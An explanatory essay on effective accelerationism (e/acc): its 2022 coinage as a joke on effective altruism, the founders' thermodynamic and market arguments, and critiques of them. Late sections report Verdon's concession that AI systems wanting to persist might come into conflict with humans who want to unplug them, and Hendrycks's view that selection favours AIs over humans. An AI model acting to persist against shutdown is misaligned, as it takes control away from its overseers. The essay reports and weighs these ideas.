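# Effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a parody of effective altruism

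## Effective altruism, accelerationism and the joke that joined them in 2022

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is the view that technology, and artificial intelligence above all, should advance as fast as possible. A handful of pseudonymous Twitter users coined the name in May 2022. They modelled it, as a joke, on effective altruism, a movement that counts the danger of an AI catastrophe among its main concerns, and took the other half from accelerationism, an older body of theory about capitalism. Within two years, venture capitalists and start-up founders were adding "e/acc" to their online profiles.

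Effective altruism (EA) is part research project and part social movement. Its members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, counting everyone's well-being equally, and then to act on the answer. *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (Dragicevic, 2022) illustrates this with a sum of about $40,000, which could train one guide dog in the United States or pay for surgery to cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness.

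AI became a higher priority for effective altruists later. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, the most popular cause, according to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. But 54% already supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, drew more effective altruists to AI safety. By 2022, about a third of EA funding went to existential risk and the long-term future.

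The term "effective altruism" came from a vote on what to call an organisation. William MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, recalls that in 2011 he and his colleagues at two Oxford charities needed a name for a joint organisation and for people like themselves, for whom their tongue-in-cheek term was "super-hardcore do-gooder". They listed candidate nouns, such as "altruist", "utilitarian" and "benetarian", and modifiers, such as "hardcore", "rational", "optimal" and "effective". On 5 December 2011 they voted on a shortlist that included the Effective Utilitarian Community and the Big Visions Network, and the Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. MacAskill thought the phrase too abstract to catch on. Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, was still leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" in March 2012, and noted in February 2013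 that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism".

The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" for a tendency he disliked. According to *u acc primer*, an introduction to one of its branches, he meant it "as an insult, a joke", and the theorist Mark Fisher apparently reclaimed it. The word now covers a family of theories holding that the forces of capitalism and technology should be intensified rather than restrained. The central figure is the British philosopher Nick Land. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) describes a movement that arrives in waves, each more urgent than the last. He argues that capitalism needs no revolutionaries because "Capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could". E/acc's founders took from him the picture of markets and technology as one self-reinforcing system,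 which they call the techno-capital machine.

In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams split accelerationism into left and right by publishing a manifesto for an anti-capitalist version, which would use capitalism's technology to get past capitalism. On Twitter the camps became l/acc and r/acc. A further camp, u/acc, for "unconditional", rejected organised political programmes altogether. According to Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, a critique of institutions was part of what the word meant. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, observes that far-right attackers who hope to speed up racial conflict now use the word "accelerationism" too. E/acc has nothing to do with them, but the word already had a
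 history when the movement adopted it in 2022.

### Six weeks in 2022

The earliest known use of the name "effective accelerationism" is in a Twitter thread that Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces. On 31 May 2022, the user @creatine_cycle wrote, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys, nbd" (no big deal), and tagged @zestular, @bayeslord and Beff Jezos, who then posted as @BasedBeff and later as @BasedBeffJezos. @zestular, whose display name was "swarthy", replied, "e/acc. effective accelerationism".

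Early on 1 June, Jezos wrote that effective accelerationism is what happens when machine-learning engineers have had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI. He told readers to "help unleash the beast, or get out of the way." Another of his tweets, which *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis dates to May, began "Introducing effective accelerationism" and invited readers to join, while describing it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", slang for a deliberately silly message. Several people replied by asking what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword.

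Also on 31 May, Swarthy published a Substack post made up of numbered theses interleaved with other people's tweets. The last thesis defines e/acc as a set of ideas and practices for maximising the probability of a "technocapital singularity" and, through it, the flourishing of consciousness. Swarthy also borrowed from Land, but seems to have missed his mood. The post repeats a passage from the end of Land's 2017 essay, in which humanity decides that it must do something and accelerationism answers, "Perhaps we ought to get started?" In the original, which Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes at greater length, the next sentence is about accelerationism's "colder variants" and ends with "it tends to laugh". Swarthy leaves that sentence out and continues in capitals with "HUMANS HAVE AGENCY RIGHT NOW".

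According to Know Your Meme, Swarthy also used that post to correct "misconceptions" that e/acc was the same thing as effective altruism or r/acc. The name sounded so much like effective altruism that he felt he had to explain the difference on the day he launched it.

On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which later readers usually treat as the founding document. They argue from thermodynamics that markets and technology should be left to develop without interference. They mention effective altruism once in their list of points, where they criticize the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work), and a footnote explains what "EA" stands for.

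All of this came before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, the two events through which most outsiders first heard of either camp. In the spring of 2022 effective altruism had money, good press and growing political ambitions, which is what bothered the people making fun of it.

### Who coined it

Popular accounts tend to credit Jezos, or Jezos and bayeslord, with founding e/acc. The New Atlantis introduces those two as the founders. Studio Dirt, an online publication, traces the canonical e/acc texts to July 2022, which leaves out Swarthy's post.

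The two men told it differently in a Twitter Space, a live audio conversation, on 3 March 2023. A rough transcript is available as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Jezos said e/acc started with a few friends talking online about the meaning of life and "ripping on" effective altruists and AI safety. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," he said. He thought "Zesty" had come up with the name. Bayeslord said the beliefs had already existed without a name. "We put a joke label on it," he said, and "the label went viral."

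Jezos's account may not be exact, because he was recalling events from nine months earlier and he hedged. The transcript was also typed quickly, and it has him calling the movement "effective acceleration". Still, his account fits the tweet of 31 May, in which @zestular, surely the "Zesty" he meant, typed the name. He probably didn't invent the story, since a joke was not the most flattering origin to offer in front of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who was in the conversation and taking the idea seriously.

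The origin of the first blog post is less clear. In a later talk, which survives as a garbled machine transcript in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, Jezos recalled that the first post appeared on "my original substack" and that a follow-up set out more principles. But at the end of the *Notes*, in July 2022, he and bayeslord had directed readers to "the original post by Swarthy". The credit given at the time is stronger evidence than the later recollection, although Jezos may have written something early that has since been lost.

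It is fairly well established that @zestular was the first person on record to use the name, that Swarthy's post is the earliest surviving statement of any length, and that Jezos and bayeslord wrote the *Notes*. Nobody can now say who contributed which idea, because the group worked the ideas out aloud, at three or four in the morning, with between five and twenty people listening.

### How the joke works

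MacAskill's voters chose "effective" from a list of modifiers and "altruism" from a list of ideals, unintentionally creating a template in which either word could easily be replaced. @zestular kept "effective" and replaced "altruism" with "accelerationism". The abbreviation "e/acc" also starts with the same two letters as "EA", so a person skimming a Twitter profile could take one movement for a branch of the other, and some people evidently did.

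People act on altruism more or less well, and the word "effective" in "effective altruism" implies that the difference is large and measurable. The word is also very hard to object to. A commenter under MacAskill's history, who worked at an oil plant and saw the job as a way of helping others, reported that people stopped arguing as soon as he used it: "How can you argue with effectiveness?" The founders of e/acc borrowed the word's air of competence for more or less the opposite advice. Many effective altruists had concluded from their calculations that AI called for great caution, whereas e/acc recommends speed without offering any calculation.

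The name's second joke is about the "/acc" labels. The letter before the slash had always indicated a position on politics, whether left, right or a refusal to have one, but "effective" does not. To a u/acc reader the phrase is close to a contradiction, since a process that nobody can steer hardly needs efficient helpers. Swarthy's theses contain the same tension, as the third holds that the force of technology and markets cannot be stopped and the ninth that humans have agency over it. It is less certain that the founders intended this joke than the first. None of them explained it in the Space, where bayeslord remarked only that accelerationism was "a little controversial" with left-wing people, because of the versions of it that had featured in left-wing news some years before. But Swarthy took care to separate e/acc from r/acc, which shows that he knew the labels he was adding to.

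"Beff Jezos" also alters a famous name, swapping the initials of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. The full handle adds "Based", internet slang for someone who does not care who disapproves. This time the borrowing is not hostile, since e/acc has no quarrel with people who build enormous companies.

By March 2023 "effective" had acquired serious meanings. Jezos said in the Space that e/acc had started as a revolt by talented engineers whom the bureaucracy of big technology companies was crushing. He said they should quit and build something, because the techno-capital machine directs capital to whatever is useful and would reward them. "That's why it's called effective accelerationism," he said. "Be effective at how you contribute to the techno-capital machine." Earlier in the same conversation he had given trolling as the reason for the name, so this looks like a meaning added later. It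 still brings e/acc much closer to effective altruism than the joke did. Jezos advised people to "find your highest point" for accelerating the machine, and 80,000 Hours, one of the two charities behind the 2011 vote, exists to give people similar advice about their careers. But Jezos measures success by the market's long-run rewards, while the charity measures it by other people's well-being.

Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, offered another reading of "effective". Andreessen had been summarising the old revolutionary argument that one should intensify capitalism to make its contradictions unbearable. Masad replied that for e/acc capitalism is "this thing that keeps giving". "It's actually good," said Andreessen, and Masad agreed, "this is the effective aspect of effective accelerationism." In this reading, "effective" describes capitalism, rather than a person's work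 as it did for Jezos, and the joke is aimed at Marxists. Masad was not in the original thread and had no special authority over the name. The label had meant very little at first, so it could easily carry both meanings, and nobody in the conversation seems to have minded that it did.

### Parody, pun or counter-brand

Other people have also joked with the "effective" template, mostly in the opposite direction. In *Effective X* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the blogger had not yet seen any further "effective" movements and suggested Effective Prescriptivism and Effective Functionalism. Commenters added Effective Limitarianism and Effective Assholism. One quoted a tweet proposing "Effective Effectivism", which would found "effective" ideologies that were actually effective at something. Another pointed to a 1990 *Calvin and Hobbes* strip about effective time management,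 a use of the adjective that predates its adoption by philosophers. Molly White called her essay on the two movements *Effective obfuscation*, and Techdirt filed *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* under the "it's-not-very-effective-if-everyone's-dead dept".

Nearly all of these parodies mock the boast in the word "effective". E/acc keeps the boast and tries to benefit from it. Unlike Effective Assholism, it also had people who already believed in accelerationism, or in what they took the word to mean.

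The word "parody" fits the name e/acc, at least when it was coined, because it closely copies "effective altruism" and the people who made it said they were trolling. What they later wrote under the name is harder to call parody. A parody of effective altruism would imitate effective altruists, perhaps with a mock charity evaluator for data centres, and neither Swarthy nor Jezos wrote anything like that. The nearest thing is Swarthy's definition, which refers to maximising a probability, but even that reads as sincere. Bayeslord said that they did not want to spend time on 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the argument about AI risk, so they did not copy its style even to mock it. The early fans' jokes were not about effective altruism either. In June 2022 one fan designed an e/acc flag with small stars for technology, market, alignment and "poasting", and another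 rewrote the Beatitudes. Readers have had trouble judging the tone ever since. In an EA Forum thread, *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, someone wrote, "Wait, I thought e/acc was ironic", and was told that its supporters "mostly seem earnest".

The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on effective altruism, as Know Your Meme says. But calling it a pun understates the motive, because Jezos said that he and his friends were out to annoy somebody.

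The name e/acc became what is better called a counter-brand, a name built on a rival's to signal opposition to it. Mother Jones describes e/acc as a "repudiation" of effective altruism, and at least one effective altruist has complained that its founders chose the name to mock effective altruists. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, White remarks that both labels give people an easy way to brand themselves as deep thinkers who do good. The branding started at once, with Jezos and bayeslord already using "e/acc" in their display names in the tweets embedded in Swarthy's post.

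The evidence suggests that little planning went into this. Jezos told the Space that e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", but bayeslord said there that they had been busy, had kept things vague without intending to, and were surprised when it spread. Bayeslord's account fits the record better. Someone designing a rival brand would not have picked a name that readers mistook for effective altruism on its first day, or expected to need a footnote explaining what effective altruism was. The label also turned out not to need the reference to effective altruism. On 8 March 2023, five days after the Space, the musician Grimes suggested "A / acc (Aligned acceleration)" on Twitter, a name that plays only on e/acc.

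## What the founders argued and how effective altruists answered

The founders' argument does not depend on effective altruism. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord mention it only as a contrast and never discuss how effective altruists reason. They start from physics, arguing that matter that is good at capturing energy tends to persist and multiply, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are better and better ways of capturing it. They also argue that competition finds such ways faster than central control does. They conclude that people should help the process along and should not insist that the intelligence it produces be human.

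Most of the replies to critics come from Jezos, whom Forbes identified in late 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before founding the AI hardware company Extropic. He has since defended the argument under his own name on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) and on Manifold in July 2026 (*Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*), where the physicist Steve Hsu was his main interviewer.

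### The physics

The Notes begin with "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and use more of it. Jezos and bayeslord take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). In their account, evolution is a special case of this principle, because things that copy themselves use free energy faster. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, because a creature that notices patterns finds more resources. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and they consider capitalism, which moves resources to the useful ones, a form of intelligence too.

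The founders derive the principle from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but no single theorem has that name. Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks each proved a result in the 1990s about systems driven away from equilibrium. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result about systems close to equilibrium.

The argument relies mainly on Crooks's theorem, which relates the probability of a process to the probability of the same process running backwards. If a process wastes ten units of thermal energy, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reversal, which is why eggs do not unscramble. But Jezos and bayeslord want to compare two different futures, and for that they would also need to know how easily matter can reach each one, not just how much energy is burned on the way. For example, a forest fire releases the energy in wood much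 faster than a living forest does, yet forests still exist. England's idea may help explain how life began, but extending it to corporations would take much more argument.

The Notes also begin by describing successful matter as converting free energy into entropy, but by the conclusion future civilisations are converting free energy "to utility at grander and grander scales". Entropy and utility are different, and Jezos and bayeslord give no theorem that leads from one to the other.

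### Variance and Fisher's theorem

The founders' case for markets does not really depend on thermodynamics, which makes it stronger. They argue that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, that information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt person at the top can spoil everything below. Much of this is familiar from older arguments against central planning. In the Twitter Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, Verdon used the pandemic as an example. He said that China made one early bet for the whole country, while American states tried different policies and found the best trade-off much faster, but he offered no figures.

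The founders also use the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. In a simple population where offspring have exactly the same fitness as their parents, the increase in one generation equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness.

Suppose three equally common types leave 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 offspring each. The average is 1.0 and the variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.007. In the next generation the types make up 30%, 33.3% and 36.7% of the population, and the average rises to about 1.007. If the types instead leave 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 offspring, the variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 and the average rises by about 0.167, so selection is 25 times as fast with five times the spread.

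The founders are right that a population without variety cannot adapt in this way. Selection also uses up variety, which is a decent argument for letting people experiment. One generation later, the gain in the second population has already fallen to about 0.119, and its average fitness can never exceed 1.5, the fitness of its best type, unless new types appear.

But fitness here measures only the number of copies. A type can spread by making everyone better off or by exploiting them, and the sum is the same either way. The sum also assumes that there will always be a next generation. Suppose the fittest type has a 1% chance of killing the entire population in each generation. Selection will still spread it, because it has the highest fitness until the disaster happens. The population then has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations, and if it dies out, no safer type is left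 for selection to favor.

Hsu, who is sympathetic to e/acc, put a version of this to Verdon on Manifold. He said people worried about AI would accept as much variance as they could get, as long as the risk of a very bad outcome for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because cutting off the extremes also cuts off the unpredictable events that innovation comes from. But engineers routinely make that trade. Aircraft, for example, have improved enormously under rules meant to prevent crashes. Verdon's own model of risk is the stock market, where wealth compounds for people who take calculated risks. But an investor who stakes everything on every bet eventually goes broke, however good the odds.

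### The "will of the universe"

Even if the physics in the Notes were right, it wouldn't show that people should act on it. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. A reader replied under the Notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer. The doctor explains that the universe wills her death so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. The doctor may be right about the ecology, but that isn't a reason to let her die. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought", and the Notes give no argument for bridging it.

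In one of several later replies, Verdon told Fridman that people have to obey thermodynamics, just as they have to obey gravity, whether or not they believe in it. But if nobody can disobey thermodynamics, people don't need a movement to urge them to obey it, and a government that regulates AI breaks no law of physics.

His slogan "accelerate or die" works better because it appeals to something people already want. He argues that those who refuse to grow will lose out to those who don't. That may be a good reason for a country or a company to keep up with its rivals, but it is a poor reason to welcome a future in which the winners share none of one's values, which is the future effective altruists worry about.

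On Manifold he argued that pain is a signal that one may be about to die, and that pleasure and pain together are a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely one is to persist. He suggested maximising persistence directly instead. But explaining why creatures evolved to feel pain doesn't settle what makes pain bad. Most people want to survive partly because of what life feels like, and would not trade that for a longer life of feeling nothing.

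The question is urgent because the Notes profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Jezos and bayeslord write that consciousness will have to move to other materials to reach the stars, and that nobody needs to fear intelligent machines with no inner life, since conscious ones would outcompete them. They give no evidence for that last claim, and if it is wrong, the process they want to speed up could fill the galaxy with machinery that experiences nothing.

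Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on extinction from AI, doubted in late 2023 that he and Verdon had much to debate. He thought they agreed about what would happen and disagreed only about whether it was terrible. That is a little unfair to Verdon, who told Fridman that the likeliest future was one in which humans augment themselves with AI. It is also awkward for utilitarian effective altruists to object to Verdon's view. Those who count the suffering of shrimp already reject the idea that only humans matter, and many people around the movement would happily run a human mind on a computer. They differ from Verdon here mostly because he is confident that competition will preserve what is worth preserving.

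### Markets as a safety mechanism

Verdon told Fridman that the market will select AIs that do what people want. He argued that whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does, so buyers will avoid unreliable systems. He compared this selection to turning wolves into dogs.

Fridman read Verdon four proposals that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had recently published: independent audits of AI labs, a third of research funding for safety, compulsory safety measures for models with dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the one-third figure arbitrary and expected auditing firms to appear without a law. He did not object to liability, which his own argument needs. But liability is a legal rule that courts enforce, so he was relying on the state more than he acknowledged. Liability is also weakest against the largest harms, because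 a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

Fridman also raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. Hendrycks agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process but concludes that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that people decide which AIs get to run, and they run the useful ones. Dogs turned out well for us because humans controlled their breeding, and Verdon's reply likewise holds only as long as people keep deciding which AIs run.

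O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also criticize this premise, though they belong to neither camp. They are post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth, and e/acc's "blind faith in markets" worries them more than its faith in technology. They argue that competition, profit and speed drive AI development and work against safety. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, and one can accept the diagnosis without wanting to give up on economic growth.

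### The fear of central control

The founders' best argument against effective altruism concerns power. Bayeslord told the Space that e/acc owed something to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom. He said, in what he admitted was a very loose paraphrase, that Bostrom recommended "a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government". "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," he said. The prospect had come to seem more realistic to him because of the pandemic and the growing political influence of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a major donor to effective altruist causes.

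Bostrom argues that if some future invention made it easy for small groups to devastate civilisation, a general ability to prevent this would require much stronger policing and global governance. He does not simply recommend either. Still, bayeslord's alarm was reasonable, because anyone who believes that AI is such an invention, as a fair number of effective altruists do, is close to recommending both.

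Verdon adds that the demand for safety has no natural stopping point. He told Fridman that someone who is 99.9999% safe can always ask for another nine and accept more surveillance to get it. He also borrows an idea from quantum computing, where engineers spread information across many parts of a machine so that one fault cannot destroy it. He argues that a system in which a few people control everything fails as soon as somebody corrupts them. Starting with good people does not help, because the position attracts people who want power. Hsu completed the argument on Manifold, saying that a ban that left out Singapore would only give Singapore the lead, so control of AI has to cover the world.

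Effective altruists can grant much of this. Concentrated power is dangerous by their own standards, and a person can want safety tests, or even slower development, without wanting a world government. Fridman made the stronger point that acceleration can also centralise power. If only a handful of companies can afford to build the best models, a race leaves those companies in charge.

Verdon proposes spreading AI widely, through open-source models and cheaper hardware, so that nobody gets far ahead. But giving everyone access includes giving it to the most dangerous people. Suppose that 1,000 groups each have a system that could cause a catastrophe, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 63%. Verdon answers that better AI will also strengthen defences. That might work for computer security,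 where defenders can patch a flaw, but fail for an engineered virus that spreads before anyone notices it. Much of the disagreement is about how often defence can keep up, which can't be determined in advance from physics.

### Verdon on effective altruism

When Fridman asked about effective altruism, Verdon was milder than in his tweets. "People trying to do good from first principles is good," he said. He objected to their "loss function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise. He said effective altruists count "hedons", or units of pleasure, which leads them to worry about pain on shrimp farms and should also lead them to approve of people scrolling TikTok forever because it feels good. E/acc measures progress in energy, which he called objective and hard to game. It uses the Kardashev scale, on which a Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet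 receives in sunlight and a Type II civilisation uses all the power its star produces.

Effective altruism does not require anyone to count hedons. A person can prefer curing 2,000 people of blindness to training one guide dog without a theory of pleasure, and on Manifold Verdon conceded that he did not know whether all effective altruists were hedonists. Energy use is also easy to game, since a civilisation could climb the scale by running many heaters. Verdon counts only energy that goes towards "sustenance and growth", which excludes the heaters but requires the judgements about value that he hoped physics would replace. TikTok came from competition for customers, which by his own theory should count in its favour.

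His other complaint was that effective altruism had become "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power, and capital", and that power corrupts people over time. This was a fair criticism in the year that a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. But it applies to any movement that succeeds, including e/acc, whose founder said in 2026 that he was aligned with the US administration.

### The cost of delay

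Verdon also argues that caution about AI harms people, because AI could cure diseases, extend lives and let civilisation support far more people. He told Fridman that we owe it to those future humans to bring about the "greater grander future".

Effective altruists take this kind of argument seriously and answer it with arithmetic. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. Including future generations, as Verdon does, makes delay much easier to justify, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's wait would prevent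 very few.

Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that waiting would not reduce it, can accept the calculation and still favor speed. Verdon declines to give a probability of doom. He told Fridman that the world is too chaotic, and that anyone who could forecast it that well would be rich from the stock market. Yet he is confident that the future will be "better and grander statistically" and that markets will favor safe AI. If the world is too chaotic to estimate the probability of doom, that should cast doubt on these predictions too.

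The most careful reply from inside effective altruism came from a writer who intensely disliked e/acc but reconstructed its arguments anyway. The argument that troubled the writer most was that technology has improved almost every measure of human welfare for two centuries, so anybody who thinks AI will be different needs hard evidence, and the pessimists have only abstract philosophy. The writer answered that AI also fits a worse pattern, in which a less capable group that meets a more capable one, as in colonisation or factory farming, has usually had to depend on its mercy. The writer added that most possible arrangements of the world would kill us, so the further a technology moves us from the present one, the more precisely we have to direct it.

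The same writer then looked for a case in which "accelerate or die" might be literally true. Asteroid strikes are so rare that humanity could spend thousands of years building AI carefully, but engineered viruses might qualify. If someone is likely to release one soon, it might be worth gambling on a superintelligence that could stop it. The writer concluded that hurrying AI would still add more danger than it removed, partly because AI also helps people design viruses. The sooner AI is due anyway, the weaker the argument for hurrying, because there is less time for someone to release a virus before it arrives.

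### What Verdon has kept and changed

By July 2026 Verdon was describing his online character as a tactic. He said on Manifold that Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes, so he had taken the position opposite to the prevailing one to pull opinion back towards the middle. He now wanted to argue with the "doomers" in person and hoped for a synthesis.

Verdon has kept most of the theory, including free energy, the Kardashev scale, and Fisher and variance, and he still regards a large gap in AI power as the greatest danger. He did not mention Jeremy England. He relied instead on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory is that living things act to keep their surprise low, and said he was preparing papers with people from Friston's school. Friston's "free energy" is a statistical quantity that organisms minimise, while the free energy Verdon wants civilisation to capture is physical. He says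 the two are correlated, a claim the papers will need to support.

Verdon's new emphasis on persistence also makes it harder for him to reassure people about AI. He says that every system tends to act in ways that help it persist, but that current models have "little to no interest in self-persistence" because they start up, do some work and shut down. He concedes that this could change, and that machines that wanted to persist might come into conflict with humans who wanted to unplug them. That is close to what the people he calls doomers have been saying, but he blames the conflict on those who predict it, because he believes that dwelling on an outcome makes it more likely.

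Verdon said he thought his views on government had "evolved". He had once wanted no centralisation at all, but now thought a balance was important. He suggested that a central body might set one broad policy, as the Federal Reserve does, and leave the details to companies. This was less of a change than it sounds, because he had already told Fridman in 2023 that the best point between centralisation and decentralisation was "always somewhere in the middle", and in 2026 he still thought no regulation was best "for now". He also wanted constitutional protection for AI-generated speech and for private ownership of AI computing power. The ownership proposal was not new either, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) had put a "Second Amendment for AI" in its headline.

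In the comparison below, e/acc's position comes from the Notes and from Verdon. Many people who use the label hold milder views, and effective altruists also disagree among themselves.

| | Effective altruism | e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Do as much good as possible with the available money and effort, usually by improving well-being | Expand civilisation and intelligence, with captured energy as the measure |
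| Whose interests count | Everyone's equally; for many members this includes animals and future people | Life and intelligence in general, with no special place for humans or biology |
| Extinction risk | A leading priority, with AI among the likeliest causes | Fear of AI is exaggerated; stagnation and concentrated power are worse dangers |
| Regulation of AI | Many favour some, from safety tests to a pause | None for now beyond liability; competition and open-source models should do the work |

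## How the label spread in 2023 and what Andreessen's manifesto took from it

In 2023, many people took up the name e/acc without the physics behind it. They came across it in live conversations, jokes and other people's profiles, at a time when effective altruism was in disgrace and AI was suddenly in the news.

### From late-night talk to profile badge

Jezos and bayeslord's first Twitter Spaces drew fewer than ten people. By December 2023 they were talking a few times a week to as many as 10,000 listeners, according to The Free Press.

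Bayeslord thought vagueness had helped e/acc. In the Space of 3 March 2023, transcribed by diyhpl.us, he said that putting out principles without long rebuttals had "minimized the legibility" of e/acc and given critics less to attack. "People who know will know," he said. He called this approach an experiment and unintentional in the same sentence, so he probably noticed the advantage afterwards. But the vagueness also led some people to conclude that e/acc opposed any work on aligning AI with human welfare. Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that bayeslord eventually declared he did not want to see "a single tweet" making that claim.

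People joined by adding "e/acc" to their profiles. In September 2023 The Irish Times (2023) reported that Andreessen had done so, as had Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Asparouhova also names Chris Prucha of Notion, Ciaran Lee of Intercom and the former US official Jim O'Neill among those who took an interest, some of whom used the tag. In December, Baker-White (2023) wrote in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* of "several dozen" Silicon Valley luminaries besides Andreessen and Tan. Nobody seems to have counted the ordinary users. Jezos had about 67,100 followers that month, according to Michelle Santiago Cortés in *E/acc rising*. She also found at least seven offshoots of the label, and a Twitter user who called such tags "pronouns for tech people".

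Will DePue, who worked at OpenAI, designed a logo shaped like an exponential curve, and Jezos ran a merchandise shop. In a talk that AlphaGrowth preserves, Jezos said that memes are "upstream of capital and technology" because culture shapes which technologies people buy and vote for.

The movement's two favourite insults were "doomer" and "decel". A doomer believes that AI will probably end in catastrophe, while a decel wants to slow things down, for whatever reason. "Decel" probably stings partly because it sounds like "incel", and e/acc's supporters also used "safetycel". "Decel" is much less precise than "doomer". In the March Space, Masad, the head of Replit, described decels as typically rich people cut off from the rest of society, while Asparouhova thought the typical decel was a timid employee of a large technology company. The word also covers both a researcher who wants safety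 tests for the most powerful models and an environmentalist who wants the economy to shrink, although the two agree on very little.

### What FTX and ChatGPT changed

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 ended effective altruism's run of good press. The New Republic said the headlines were leading people to question the philosophy Bankman-Fried had promoted, and The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quoted the journalist Eric Levitz as saying that some of the movement's institutions were "suddenly broke". Bayeslord told the March Space that the affair was a "massive embarrassment" for effective altruists and no accident. He blamed their confidence that they could plan for the distant future and bet on unlikely events. Masad said they had given up "ethics by spreadsheet" and were retreating to the narrower subject of AGI.

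After a donor's fraud, a joke about effective altruism no longer needed explaining, and the people who had made it early could look prescient. The fraud was not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

ChatGPT gave people a practical reason to repeat the joke. Asparouhova argues that ChatGPT's success turned AI safety, until then a niche subculture, into an unlikely public face of the controversy over AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed it. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction. People who wanted AI soon now had proposals to oppose, and e/acc was a ready-made name for their opposition. FTX made effective altruism easier to mock, but ChatGPT probably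 did more to spread e/acc, because it brought in people who had never cared about effective altruism.

Asparouhova thinks e/acc also appealed to many technologists who did not work on AI but were tired of a decade of public hostility to their industry. That would explain some of the label's odder uses. Augustus Doricko, a 23-year-old who seeds clouds to make rain, told The Free Press that e/acc was his generation's revolt against a "death cult". Prucha described a campaign group for better local government in San Francisco as e/acc's first physical manifestation.

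### "Is that e/acc?"

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the most valuable recruit. When Masad asked him in the March Space how he had come to accelerationism, he said, "I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist, you tell me," but called himself an "un-ironic" accelerationist.

He said that most accelerationists, on the left or the right, want to speed things up in order to break them, but he wanted speed because people need more material progress. He thought the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, not too much change. Stagnation, he argued, deprives people of improvements and also makes politics more bitter, because without growth one group can gain only if another loses. So society should "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". He asked, "Is that e/acc?", and Jezos told him he had "nailed it".

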